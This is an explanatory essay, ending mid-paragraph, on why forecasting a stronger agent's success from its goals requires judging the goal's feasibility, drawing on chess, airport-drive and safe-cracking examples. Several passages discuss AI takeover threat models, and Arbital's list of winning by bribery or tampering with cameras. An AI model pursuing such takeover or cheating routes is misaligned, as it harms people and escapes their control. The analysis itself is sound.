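# Why predicting a stronger agent from its goals requires knowing which goals are feasible

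## How an agent's goal can predict an outcome

Goal-based prediction means forecasting an outcome from what an agent wants and how capable it is, without forecasting its actions. People do this all the time. Someone who calls a plumber about a leak expects a dry floor by evening without knowing which tools the plumber will use or in what order. The method matters most when the predictor, the person or system making the forecast, faces a stronger agent, one that can find better plans than the predictor can in the relevant domain. The predictor can't work out what such an agent will do next, so the agent's goal is often the best remaining basis for a forecast.

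In an early account from the philosophy of mind, *Intentional Systems* (1971), Daniel Dennett asked how a human opponent might predict the moves of a chess computer. The opponent could trace the physical events inside the machine (the "physical stance") or follow the instructions of its program (the "design stance"). Dennett thought the best programs of the day were already too complex for even their designers to predict by either method. That left the "intentional stance", in which the opponent assumes that the machine has certain goals and information, works out the most rational move given the rules and the position, and predicts that move.

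Dennett also saw that this could fail if the opponent is wrong about the machine's goals or information, if several moves are equally rational, or if the opponent is worse than the machine at finding the best move. A predictor who faces a stronger agent always has this last problem. Later writers still started from the goal, but they predicted the final result instead of the next move.

### Kasparov and the drive to the airport

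In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, plays better than "Mr. G", a grandmaster who is not a contender for the title. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell their skill levels apart. If asked to predict either man's move in a given position, he can only name the best move he sees himself, which would be the same for both. His belief that Kasparov is better therefore doesn't change which moves he predicts.

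He expects the game to end in a winning position for Kasparov, and the more highly he rates Kasparov over Mr. G, the more probable he thinks this is. So many positions would count as a win that he can say almost nothing about where the pieces will be. His forecast is still informative, because a draw or a win for Mr. G would be evidence against it.

In Yudkowsky's second example, he is visiting a strange city and a local friend offers to drive him to the airport. At each junction, he has no idea whether the car will turn left, turn right or go straight on. Yet even before he gets into the car, he is confident that they will reach the airport. He would have made the same prediction if the friend had lived in another part of the city, even though every turn would have been different.

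Most predictions work differently. An astronomer predicts where the planets will be next year by starting from where they are now and running a model forward step by step. Some problems allow a shortcut. If a coin starts heads up and someone turns it over once a minute, we can work out that it will show heads after a hundred minutes without tracing each turn. But the same rule also gives the answer for minute 37. Yudkowsky's model of his friend predicts where the journey will end without predicting any of the steps along the way, and it does not need the starting point as an input.

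Yudkowsky says the prediction does require some knowledge of the friend. The friend must want him to catch the flight and must plan well enough to get him there. Yudkowsky must also believe that the friend "knows enough about the city" to drive across it. He describes this last requirement as a very abstract relation between the friend and the city, since he can believe it without knowing any of the streets or any particular thing the friend knows.

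Readers of the essay questioned whether any of this was remarkable. One pointed out that a pinball's path is also very hard to calculate, yet the ball still ends up in the hole at the bottom, and nobody considers gravity intelligent. Another reader gave what seems to be the right answer, that someone who knows the odds of each bounce can derive from those odds alone that the ball will reach the bottom. But predicting the result of Kasparov's game from the odds of each of his moves also requires knowing that he is trying to win.

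A third commenter compared the driver to a thermostat. When it is set to 20°C, the room's temperature becomes predictable, but when the heating comes on depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The commenter did not find this mysterious, because the device selects its actions for their effect on the temperature. This explains the pattern well enough, but not how a predictor knows that a given system can select such actions. For Kasparov, the commenter's evidence was his record of beating other masters.

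### The same forecast of every move, and opposite forecasts of the game

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines the term as being unsure of a smarter agent's actions while being more confident of their result. The term is named after Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The definition builds on Vinge's difficulty, which is that an author cannot work out what a much cleverer character would do.

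IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3.5–2.5 in a 1997 match (*Chess and Informatics*, lecture slides). Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's moves could have played as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states the general rule that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Roman Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) makes the same argument as a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

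A reader of the Arbital entry objected that a patient person could predict every move Deep Blue makes by carrying out its calculations on paper. That is true in theory, but it would take impossibly long, and the person would be doing the machine's work by hand. The principle is best read as a limit on what predictors can foresee by their own judgement in the time they have. It also does not apply in very simple, closed domains such as noughts and crosses, where an adult who has mastered the game already knows the best play and no opponent, however intelligent, can improve on it.

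The second half of the definition, the confidence about results, is harder to explain, because a game is just a sequence of moves and it is unclear how someone could know more about its end than about the moves that lead there. Arbital explains this with a thought experiment. Suppose that you play against Deep Blue and, before each of its turns, write down a probability for every legal move. You don't need much skill to be well calibrated, meaning that moves you give 5% occur about 5% of the time. If there are twenty legal moves, you can simply give each one 5%. Now imagine a player called RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random using the probabilities you wrote down for Deep Blue. In any position, you give RandomBlue's possible moves the same probabilities as Deep Blue's, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

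A simplified game with ten critical positions shows where the difference comes from. In each position, two moves look equally good to you, but one keeps the win and the other gives it up. You give each move a 50% probability for both opponents.

- Against Deep Blue, the 50% expresses your own ignorance of which move is good. You also believe that Deep Blue will find the good one, so you expect it to come through all ten positions.
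- Against RandomBlue, the 50% describes a coin toss. The chance of ten good moves in a row is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024.

The belief that Deep Blue's choice of move correlates with the move's quality distinguishes the two cases, and no list of move probabilities includes that belief.

The same belief governs how you should react to a surprise. Deep Blue estimates its chance of winning after each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate. If you give a move a probability of 2%, you think there is a 2% chance that Deep Blue will rate it highest. If Deep Blue then plays that move, it rated the move above every alternative, including the one you thought best. The most likely explanation is that the move is much stronger than you realised, so you should lower your estimate of your own chance of winning. If RandomBlue plays a move to which you gave a probability of 2%, its random choice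 is probably a bad move, so you should raise your estimate.

Only a predictor with limited computing power can be confident of an outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it. A predictor with unlimited computing power would know the good move in each of the ten positions and give it a probability of 100%. RandomBlue, drawing from that forecast, would then play exactly as well as Deep Blue, and the puzzle would disappear. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, makes the corresponding point about an agent that reasons about its own future self. Classical Bayesian decision theory assumes logical omniscience, which means that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. If such a reasoner knows that its future actions will be rational, it also knows which policy it will follow.

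### Alice and Bob

Demski defines agency by this relation between a predictor and a stronger agent. Bob, the predictor, believes that Alice knows everything he knows and possibly more. He may dislike her goals, but he expects her actions to serve them at least as well as the best plan he can think of. Since he cannot work out what she will do, he can narrow down his expectations only by asking what would be good or bad for her goals. Demski calls what Bob sees in Alice "Vingean agency". Alice has it only relative to Bob, and she would lose it if he came to understand more than she does, because he could then predict her directly.

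The definition shows how much Bob's confidence depends on his own plans. If Alice wants to reach the airport and Bob knows a route that would get her there in time, he can expect her to arrive, by his route or a better one. If he can't think of any route, he knows only that she should do no worse than he would. Since he would fail, he can't predict from this whether she will arrive.

In *Meaning and Agency*, a post from December 2023, Demski returns to the airport drive and formalizes the idea in what he presents as a sketch of Dennett's intentional stance. He first describes Yudkowsky's earlier measure of an agent's strength. Given a ranking of outcomes, such as earlier and later arrivals, it measures how much better the actual outcome is than a baseline of what would happen without the agent's guidance. In the airport case, the baseline is a friend who, like RandomBlue, chooses at random,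 with the passenger's own forecast supplying the odds for each turn. Demski finds this baseline artificial because the passenger has to forget that the driver is competent in order to construct it.

His replacement, which he calls endorsement, works with the observer's honest beliefs. With Bob as the observer, let A be the set of actions open to Alice, and let C(A) be the action that Bob would choose if he were pursuing her goal with his own beliefs. Bob endorses Alice's choices when

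C(A | Alice chose a) = a.

Once Bob learns what Alice chose, he would choose it too. In the simplest case, two people think a tossed coin is equally likely to have landed heads or tails, and then one of them looks. The other should now adopt whatever the first believes about the coin, because the first is better informed, though not necessarily infallible.

A weaker predictor can endorse a stronger agent's choices, meaning that it trusts them, without expecting the agent to succeed. If Bob believes a chess position is lost whatever happens, he could endorse every move Alice makes and still expect her to lose.

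### From the chessboard to the world

Writers on advanced AI have also used goals to predict outcomes well beyond games. Yampolskiy quotes a comment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who doubted Vinge's view that the future becomes unpredictable once superhuman intelligence exists. Bostrom reasoned that advanced technology would give such minds a great ability to make the world conform to their values. One could then argue that predicting the long-run state of the world only requires finding out what the creators of those minds will value. He treated the forecasts as a small set of hypotheses, one for each plausible set of values.

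Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the strongest current version of the claim. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) argues that the default outcome of building superhuman AI is that people lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). They use the chess engine Stockfish 17 as an example in the book's online supplement, on a page titled *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* They could not predict its moves in a game against them, but they could easily predict the winner. They argue that the same applies to AIs that act in the real world, and that the smarter these AIs are, the harder it is to predict exactly what they do and the easier it is to predict that "they'll reach whatever destination they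 were steering toward."

A footnote explains why the chess forecast works, in terms close to Arbital's. The rules of chess determine every possible game, but no player can see all the consequences of the rules. A smarter player knows more of these consequences than you do, so a move that surprises you is evidence that you had missed a fact about the game.

In the 2008 example, Yudkowsky was confident about one familiar errand, partly because his friend knew the city. The 2025 claim extends that confidence to any goal and treats success as more predictable the more intelligent the agent is. Both examples involve goals that are clearly feasible, since Stockfish can beat a human amateur and people drive to the airport every day. But even if the friend wanted to help, planned well and knew every street, the passenger would still miss the flight if a flood had closed every road to the airport.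 Before predicting that an agent will achieve its goal, the predictor therefore has to ask whether the goal can be achieved.

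## What it means for a goal to be feasible

Suppose the flood has left one road to the airport above water, with a police officer at a barrier across it. The officer turns most cars back but would let through anyone who shows a plane ticket. The driver doesn't know this, and when he sees the barrier he will turn round and look for another road. Whether he can get his passenger to the airport depends on what "can" means, and people use it in at least four senses here.

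In the table below, *a* is a plan the agent could follow, *e* is a way everyone else might behave, and *e\** is the way they will actually behave, including how they would respond to the agent's plan.

| Sense | Condition | The driver at the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | Some *a* and some *e* together lead to the goal | Yes, because the officer could lift the barrier |
| Forceable | Some *a* leads to the goal for every *e* | No, because the officer could refuse |
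| Feasible | For some *a*, the probability of reaching the goal given *a* and *e\** is close to 1 | Yes, because showing the ticket would work |
| Probable if tried | The probability of reaching the goal, given that the agent tries, is close to 1 | No, because the driver will turn round |

Every forceable goal is feasible, because a plan that works however other people behave also works given how they actually behave. Every feasible goal is possible, and a goal is feasible if the agent would probably achieve it by trying. If the agent would succeed 90% of the time, at least one of the plans it might adopt succeeds at least 90% of the time, because an average can't be higher than everything it averages. But a possible goal may not be feasible, a feasible goal may not be forceable, and an agent that tries to achieve a feasible goal may still be likely to fail.

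### What an agent can force

Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman devised alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), a formal language for forceability, to describe systems such as computer networks, whose components act independently. As Jamroga and Ågotnes explain in *Constructive Knowledge*, the formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that the group of agents A has a joint strategy to make φ true no matter what the other agents do. A strategy is a conditional plan that gives an action for every situation the group might meet. One of their sample formulas, for example, means that James Bond has an infallible plan to win eventually. A formula of this kind is true if at least one strategy makes φ come true in every course of events that could follow from it.

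The group can be any size. At the barrier, the driver and the officer together have a strategy for reaching the airport, but the driver alone does not. Jamroga (2003), in *Some Remarks on Alternating Temporal Epistemic Logic*, notes that the formula reduces to older ideas at the two extremes. If A includes every agent, the formula means only that φ is possible, and if A is empty, it means that φ will happen whatever anyone does.

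In a two-player game of pure conflict, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the value of the game is the result each side can guarantee itself by perfect play. Let u(s, t) be the first player's result when the first player uses strategy s and the second uses strategy t. The value is then

v = max_s min_t u(s, t) = min_t max_s u(s, t).

The first expression describes a player who picks the strategy with the best worst-case result. The second describes an opponent who picks the strategy that most limits the first player's best possible result. Since the two are equal, neither side can force anything better than v. In noughts and crosses the value is a draw, because each side can avoid losing.

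Players who act without seeing each other's choices may need to randomise. In a guessing game from *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies* (2014), agent A secretly picks 0 or 1, and then agent B picks 0 or 1. A wins if the numbers match and B wins if they differ. A player who always picked the same number would lose to an opponent who noticed. Each player can guarantee an even chance of winning by tossing a coin, and that even chance is the value of the game. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player game of pure conflict has a value if the players may randomise.

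The value is a good forecast of the result when both players are perfect. Real opponents make mistakes, so a player can do better than the value against them. A strong chess player who is a queen down against a beginner may still be likely to win, so the win is feasible even though a perfect opponent would never allow it.

### The code to the safe

Standard ATL assumes that agents always know the current state of the world. Jamroga and Ågotnes use a story about a banker and a robber to show what goes wrong without that assumption. The banker knows the five-digit code to a safe and sometimes changes it. The robber doesn't know the code, and if he types a wrong one, the vault door closes and traps him inside.

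The robber would open the safe every time if he typed 00000 when the code is 00000, 00001 when it is 00001, and so on. He can't follow this rule, because the vault looks the same to him whatever the code is. Logicians therefore usually count only "uniform" strategies, which prescribe the same action in any two situations that the agent can't tell apart.

This restriction doesn't fully capture what the robber lacks. Suppose the banker sets the code to 23087. "Type 23087" is a uniform strategy, since it requires the same action in every situation, and it would open the safe. The robber knows that some strategy of this kind would work, but he doesn't know which one. If he picks a code at random, his chance of success is 1 in 100,000.

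Philosophers would say that the robber knows *de dicto* that a winning strategy exists, but does not know *de re*, of any particular strategy, that it wins. Similarly, once A has chosen in the guessing game, B knows that she has a winning reply whatever number A picked, but not which reply it is. Jamroga and van der Hoek (2004) drew this contrast between an agent knowing that he has a suitable strategy and knowing the strategy itself. For teams, *Dynamic Epistemic Logic Games with Epistemic Temporal Goals* (2020) distinguishes a strategy that is in fact winning from one that every member knows to be winning.

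Jamroga and Ågotnes build the stronger requirement into their logic. An agent has practical knowledge only if a single strategy works in every situation the agent considers possible. "Type 23087" fails this test because, for all the robber knows, the code might be 23088.

The same distinction appears in the philosophy of action. In *Ability and possibility*, Schwarz (2020) imagines Maisy in front of a safe whose combination she doesn't know. She can dial the right number, so she can open the safe in a weak sense that Schwarz calls "effective". She can't open it "transparently", which roughly means that she can't do it just by deciding to. In another example, Charley can play the Moonlight Sonata but doesn't know that it is Eddie's favourite piece. If Charley wanted to play Eddie's favourite piece, his effective ability to do so would be a poor reason to predict that he would.

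An outside predictor can foresee a player's success without knowing the strategy that leads to it. Someone who sees an accomplice hand the robber a note with the code on it can expect the safe to open without having read the code. Yudkowsky's airport passenger was in the same position. It is nearly true, though, that a player must know the strategy to foresee his own success. *On the Relationship between Playing Rationally and Knowing how to Play* reports a proof that a rational player knows he will succeed if, and only if, he knows how to play to succeed.

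### Red or black

A goal can also be infeasible because it is too specific. Kenny (1976), in *Human abilities and dynamic modalities*, considers a person drawing from a pack of cards, who can pick a card that is either red or black but cannot pick a red one or a black one on request. Similarly, a novice at darts may be able to hit the board but not its top half or bottom half at will.

This breaks a rule that holds for ordinary possibility. If it is possible that a card will be red or black, then it is possible that it will be red or possible that it will be black. Kenny concluded that ability follows a different logic. The definition of a forceable goal shows how that can happen, if we treat the shuffled pack as one of the "other agents". A goal is then forceable only if some action achieves it however the cards are ordered. Any draw produces a red or black card in every order, but no draw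 produces a red card in every order.

Philosophers still argue about whether ability requires this much control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) reports Alfred Mele's distinction between simple ability and intentional ability, which requires some control over the result. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die had only the simple ability to do so. Mandelkern points out that two natural ideas conflict. One is that people are able to do only what they control, and the other is that doing something proves you were able to do it. Someone who draws a red card by luck was able to do so according to the second idea, but not the first. The dispute makes little difference to forecasting, since a predictor should give red a 50% chance before the draw however we use the word "able".

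Whether drawing a red card is a feasible goal depends on when the card's colour is fixed. If the cards already lie face down on a table, half of them are red, and picking up any of those would succeed. The goal is feasible, and the player's only problem, like the robber's, is not knowing which option works. Now suppose the player names a position in the pack, such as third from the top, and a machine then shuffles the cards at random. Every position has a 50% chance of being red, so no course of action makes either colour very probable. Naming any position is still certain to produce a red or a black card, so the broad goal of getting one or the other is feasible, but neither of the narrower goals is.

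A card game in Jamroga's paper shows how whether a goal is feasible can depend on information. The pack has three cards, and the ace beats the king, the king beats the queen, and the queen beats the ace. Two players receive one card each. The first player may keep his card or trade it for the one left over, and then the better card wins.

Suppose the first player holds the ace. If his opponent has the king, keeping the ace wins, and trading it for the queen loses. If his opponent has the queen, keeping the ace loses, and trading it for the king wins. The same holds for the other two cards, so in every deal exactly one of his two choices wins. An earlier logic that combined ATL with knowledge therefore implied that he could bring about a win. Jamroga objected that the player "may happen to win" but cannot recognise the right choice until it is too late.

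Any rule the first player can follow gives him exactly a 50% chance of winning a random deal, because his opponent is equally likely to hold either of the other two cards. If he could see his opponent's card before choosing, he could win every time, even though the rules and the odds of each deal would be the same.

Other people's choices can have the same effect as the shuffle. Even if Kasparov was almost certain to beat Mr. G, he could not have chosen the exact final position in advance, because it also depended on Mr. G's replies. A predictor may therefore be right that an agent can reach a broad goal but wrong about every specific version of it.

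### Success conditional on trying

Moral and political philosophers came to feasibility through the principle that "ought" implies "can". If nobody can do something, it seems wrong to say that anyone ought to do it. In *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, Brennan and Southwood (2007) asked what "can" should mean in this principle and tested several answers against examples.

Brennan and Southwood proposed that an action is feasible when it has a reasonable probability of success conditional on trying. Logical possibility is too weak a test. A person with no medical training could perform brain surgery successfully without contradiction or breaking a law of nature, but it isn't feasible for him because he would fail if he tried. A feasible action also doesn't have to be likely to happen. A father may be so lazy that he will almost certainly stay in bed on Saturday instead of going to his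 daughter's hockey game, but going is still feasible because he would easily succeed if he tried.

Five years later, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, began from the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if we could bring it about. They used one test for whether something is feasible at all and another for how feasible it is. On the second test, a reform is more feasible the more likely it is to succeed if attempted. According to a closely related account of individual ability, a person is able to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried.

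Whether a goal counts as feasible depends on how we describe what the agent is trying to do. Suppose Maisy doesn't know that a safe's combination is 448-961-5237. If she tried to open the safe, she would almost certainly fail, but if she tried to dial 448-961-5237, she would succeed and the safe would open.

Critics have also objected that some obstacles stop people from trying at all. A man with severe arachnophobia may be physically able to pick up a spider, so he would succeed if he tried. The conditional account then classes this as feasible, even if his fear prevents him from forming the intention. Schwarz therefore counts only the intentions that are "available" to a person, but admits that it is hard to say how strong a fear must be to make an intention unavailable. Another proposal is to ask how likely the person would be to succeed if offered suitable incentives. This would separate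 the lazy father, who might get up for a small reward, from a man whom no reward could persuade to touch a spider.

The objection matters less for goal-based prediction than for ethics, because the predictor starts with an agent that wants the goal and can usually assume it will try. The exception is when the goal requires a step the agent cannot take. A driver may want to reach the airport but be too frightened to cross the only bridge on the way. If a predictor knows only that the driver wants to get there, plans well and knows the roads, they will wrongly expect him to arrive.

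A more serious problem is that the conditional account makes feasibility too close to the forecast. If we already know that an agent will try, "it would probably succeed if it tried" just means it will probably succeed. A predictor who could judge this directly would not need to reason from the agent's goal and capability. The account also combines the question of whether the patient's condition is operable with the question of how good the surgeon is, and the predictor needs to keep these apart. If the condition is inoperable, a leading neurosurgeon would fail just as the untrained man would, so choosing a better surgeon could help only if the condition is operable.

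### The sense used from here on

From here on, a goal is feasible if at least one course of action open to the agent would very probably achieve it, given the world and what other agents will actually do. A course of action is a plan the agent could follow using the information it would have at each step. "Type whatever the code is" therefore counts only if the agent has a way to learn the code. The plan can include steps for getting information, so a robber could bribe the banker for the code and then type it. Courses of action the agent could not bring itself to take are not open to it.

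Skill here means the probability that the agent finds and carries out a successful course of action, if one exists. This is broader than the everyday meaning. Schwarz says that Maisy, who doesn't know the combination, lacks information rather than skill. Under this definition, her ignorance counts as low skill because it prevents her from finding the action that works.

Under this definition, opening the safe is feasible for the robber while the banker is at lunch, and brain surgery may be feasible for the untrained man if his hands could make the right movements. In ordinary speech, most people would say that neither is feasible. But the definition helps a predictor because better planning alone doesn't make a goal feasible. A predictor who learns that the agent is cleverer than it seemed has reason to raise its estimate of the agent's skill, but not to treat the flooded roads as open.

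Whether a goal is feasible depends on what the agent has to work with. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court, with no racquet or ball, still has what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a general ability to serve, but she lacks the specific ability to serve now. Only the specific ability would support predicting that she is about to serve. Wiens (2014) bases a rival to the conditional account on resources. He extends the economist's production possibility frontier, which marks the most an economy can produce with what it has, to all-purpose resources such as money. Roughly, a state of affairs is feasible only if the available resources are enough to bring it about.

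Resources also depend on the deadline, because an agent with more time can acquire more of them. The tennis player can't serve in the next minute, but by the weekend she could buy a racquet and travel to a court. An agent can also lose options as time passes. In an example by Walter Sinnott-Armstrong that Brennan and Southwood discuss, Adams promises at noon to meet Brown at six. Instead, at five he goes to see a film at a cinema 65 minutes from the meeting place. Keeping the promise is feasible at noon but not once he is at the cinema at five, even if he then wants to keep it.

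Feasibility also depends on the other agents involved. The driver's ticket gets him past an officer who lets travellers through, but not past one with orders to stop every car. "Reaching the airport" is therefore an incomplete description of a goal until the predictor specifies the deadline, what the driver has and knows, and whom he faces.

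## Why the prediction fails without a judgement of feasibility

People who forecast that a stronger agent will get what it wants usually rely on an argument like this:

1. The agent wants G.
2. The agent is highly skilled.
3. So the agent will very probably achieve G.

The conclusion doesn't follow without the further premise that G is feasible. Skilled agents choose well from the options they have, so their skill helps the predictor only if one of those options leads to G. If none does, a more skilled agent will fail too, though perhaps with smaller losses.

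Suppose a company wants to find oil under land it has leased. A good team of geologists will probably find the oil if it is there, but even the best team can't find oil under land that has none. An investor who knows only that the company has hired the best team doesn't know whether to expect it to find oil.

### Putting the argument into numbers

Let f be the predictor's probability that G is feasible, and let s be the agent's skill. If we ignore luck, the agent achieves G only when G is feasible and the agent finds and carries out a plan that works, so

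P(G achieved) = f × s.

This doesn't assume that skill and feasibility are independent, because s is already a probability given that G is feasible.

Say the investor thinks there is a 50% chance of oil, so f = 0.5. The forecast changes as follows when the company hires better geologists.

| Skill (s) | Chance of finding oil (f × s) | Chance that there is no oil | Chance that the team misses oil that is there |
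|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.495 | 0.50 | 0.005 |

A better team almost eliminates the risk of missing the oil but doesn't reduce the risk that there isn't any. An empty plot accounts for about 71% of the total chance of failure with the weakest team and 99% with the strongest. The forecast chance of success never rises above 0.5, however good the geologists are. As the team gets stronger, the remaining uncertainty is therefore increasingly about whether there is any oil (f).

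Improving the team has made the outcome harder to predict. With the weakest team, the investor could bet on failure and expect to win 70% of the time, but with the strongest, the result is almost a coin toss. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that smarter AIs more predictably reach their destination. This is true if the destination is very likely to be feasible, but they state the rule without that condition. If f = 0.95, raising s from 0.6 to 0.99 raises the forecast from 0.57 to 0.94.

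Allowing for luck changes the numbers but not the argument. An agent sometimes achieves a goal that no plan would very probably achieve, as when someone draws a red card from a shuffled pack. If ℓ is the chance of success when G isn't feasible, the full formula is

P(G achieved) = f × s + (1 − f) × ℓ.

With f = 0.5, s = 0.99 and ℓ = 0.1, the forecast is 0.545 instead of 0.495. Skill can raise ℓ too, but only to the chance offered by the best plan available. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) includes a definition of intention that has this limit built in. An agent with perfect knowledge of its environment and an optimal design intends to reach a set of states if and only if its policy, or rule for choosing actions, satisfies

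P_π(reach) = P_max(reach).

The left side is the probability that the agent's policy π reaches those states, and the right side is the highest probability any policy could achieve. If that maximum is 10%, even a perfect agent fails nine times out of ten.

Greater strength raises f only when it gives the agent more options, as extra money or equipment can. Extra intelligence raises s instead, because it helps the agent notice plans that were already open to it, including inventions it could have made with the materials it had.

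### Noughts and crosses

Suppose a computer plays both chess and noughts and crosses perfectly, and wants to win at both. Its opponent is an adult who plays chess badly but knows how to avoid losing at noughts and crosses. We should expect the computer to win at chess, because the opponent will make mistakes that allow a win, and to draw at noughts and crosses, because the opponent will make none. The computer's goal and skill are the same in both games, so neither explains why the forecasts differ.

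The computer could still set a trap. It takes a corner, the opponent takes the centre, and the computer takes the opposite corner. If the opponent then takes one of the two remaining corners, the computer blocks by taking the last one, which also threatens to complete two lines, and the opponent can stop only one. But if the opponent plays on an edge instead, correct play leads to a draw. Winning is feasible against an opponent who will fall for this trap, but not against one who knows the answer to every trap, in which case f is zero. A spectator who thinks there is a 20% chance that the opponent is a novice who will fall for some trap should give even a perfect player no more than a 20% chance of winning.

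*Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) defines the "scope of agency" for a goal as the gap between the best and the worst policy's chances of reaching it. In noughts and crosses against an opponent who never makes a mistake, even the best player can't win, so the scope for winning is zero. The scope for avoiding a loss is large, because a good player will always draw and a bad one may lose. A predictor who learns that the computer is highly skilled should therefore become more confident that it won't lose, but no more confident that it will win.

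A draw is certain only if both sides keep to the rules. In *Logical game*, Yudkowsky distinguishes real games from "logical" ones, in which we imagine that the universe contains only the board and two players, and that the rules are unbreakable laws of physics. In a real game, a player could bribe or drug the opponent, or move the pieces when nobody is looking. The argument that no intelligence can beat a competent opponent applies to the logical game.

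Larger games can also be unwinnable from some positions. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* argues that "sometimes there is no path to victory, no matter how smart you are." Its example is a chess player a hundred times smarter than any human, starting with only a king and pawns. Even a casual player with a full set of pieces could beat it.

That conclusion is correct, but the essay then treats conquering the world as another such game, one that no lone superintelligence could consistently win. This judgement of feasibility sets f close to zero, and it needs as much support as a judgement that sets f close to one. Most chess players can see that a king and eight pawns will lose to a full army, but nobody can check the claim about the world in that way. The essay's main support for it is that humanity is a vast, chaotic system, and that an agent unable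 to predict next week's weather could hardly conquer it. A commenter replied that an agent doesn't have to predict the weather if its plan works in any weather. Another thought it more likely that people would hand control to an AI voluntarily than that it would have to defeat them. Both comments describe possibilities that the essay would have to rule out, though neither shows that conquest is feasible.

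### Predicting the best outcome the agent can reach

A defender of goal-based prediction might give up predicting G and predict instead that the agent will bring about whatever it likes best among the outcomes it can reach. If U ranks outcomes by the agent's preferences and R is the set of outcomes it can reliably reach, the forecast for a perfectly skilled agent is

argmax U(o), for o in R.

Suppose a player of noughts and crosses prefers a win to a draw and a draw to a loss. Against a competent opponent, the player can reach only a draw or a loss, so we should predict a draw. A predictor who knows the player's preferences but not which outcomes the player can reach can't work this out.

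Return to the drive to the airport during a flood. The friend most wants his passenger to catch the six o'clock flight. If that is impossible, he wants him to catch the one at nine, and if that is impossible too, he will take him home. The passenger thinks there is a 50% chance that some route would get them there in time for the first flight. If there isn't one, he thinks there is a 60% chance that they could make the second. With a perfect driver, his forecast should be:

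- a 50% chance of catching the six o'clock flight
- a 30% chance of catching the nine o'clock flight (0.5 × 0.6)
- a 20% chance of going home (0.5 × 0.4).

The passenger has had to judge the feasibility of two outcomes instead of one, and he still can't predict any of the three with confidence. A longer list of outcomes would require more such judgements.

For most real goals, nobody can write the list. The reference entry *rich domain* calls a domain "rich", relative to our own intelligence, if its space of strategies is too large and irregular for us to search for all the best ones, and if what we know about how it works doesn't let us easily rule out that some event will occur or that an agent could obtain some goal. The entry's spectrum runs from logical noughts and crosses, through logical chess and Go, to the real-world version of noughts and crosses, the human brain, the internet and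 finally the world as a whole. In a rich domain, the predictor by definition can't easily tell where R ends.

Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* shows how many options a player has even in a single game of chess. The player could annoy the opponent, offer to let them win future games, bribe the referees, or tamper with the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated. The last option it lists is to achieve the purpose of winning in an entirely different way, so the predictor would also need to know why the player wanted to win.

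The laws of physics help the predictor rule out some ambitions. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that even a superintelligence must obey the conservation of energy, so it would need equipment to extract energy from natural sources. But a huge number of outcomes are consistent with the conservation of energy, and the predictor needs to know which of them the agent can reach.

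The revised forecast may also become too weak to be proved wrong. A draw would have counted against Yudkowsky's prediction that Kasparov would win. But if we predict only that an agent will do as well as it can, we can explain any result afterwards by saying that nothing better was possible. The forecast is testable only if the predictor says in advance what the agent can achieve.

### Treating the attempt as evidence

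A better defence is that strong agents avoid wasting time. If a strong agent pursues a goal, it has probably checked that the goal is achievable, so the predictor can rely on the agent's judgement instead of making its own.

Demski illustrates this kind of inference with Alice and Bob. If Bob knows that Alice wants cheese and sees her start walking in some direction, he can conclude that she probably thinks there is cheese that way. Since he also believes that she knows everything he does and possibly more, he can conclude that she is probably right.

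We can calculate how much an attempt should change the forecast. Suppose the predictor initially gives a goal a 30% chance of being feasible. The agent would attempt it 90% of the time if it were feasible and 20% of the time if it weren't. By Bayes' theorem,

P(feasible | attempt) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66.

The attempt has more than doubled f. If the agent's skill is 0.99, the forecast of success rises from about 0.30 to 0.65. The predictor made this gain without learning anything about how the agent would achieve the goal.

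The gain depends on the agent rarely attempting infeasible goals. If it attempted them 50% of the time, f would rise only to 0.44. If it attempted them 90% of the time, the same rate as for feasible goals, f would stay at 0.3. Being clever doesn't guarantee that an agent will be selective, because it is often rational to try something that will probably fail. Roughly, an attempt is worthwhile when

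chance of success × value of success > cost of trying.

A surgeon may operate on a patient who would otherwise certainly die, even if the operation works only one time in twenty. The patient's family would be wrong to conclude that the patient will probably live just because the surgeon is brilliant and willing to operate.

An agent may attempt something unlikely to succeed when trying takes little effort, just as it may when success would be very valuable. Someone looking for work may apply for a job they have almost no chance of getting, because the application takes ten minutes. A burglar may try every door handle in a row of parked cars, so we learn almost nothing about whether a particular car is unlocked from seeing him reach for its handle.

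An agent may also attempt a task because someone told it to. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, measured how often AI systems carry on with assigned tasks that they can't complete. They took tasks that three AI models had all completed using a fixed set of software tools, then removed the tools that every successful run had used. In a payment task, this might be the tool that makes the payment. Human checkers examined a sample of 283 altered tasks and confirmed that over 94% were infeasible.

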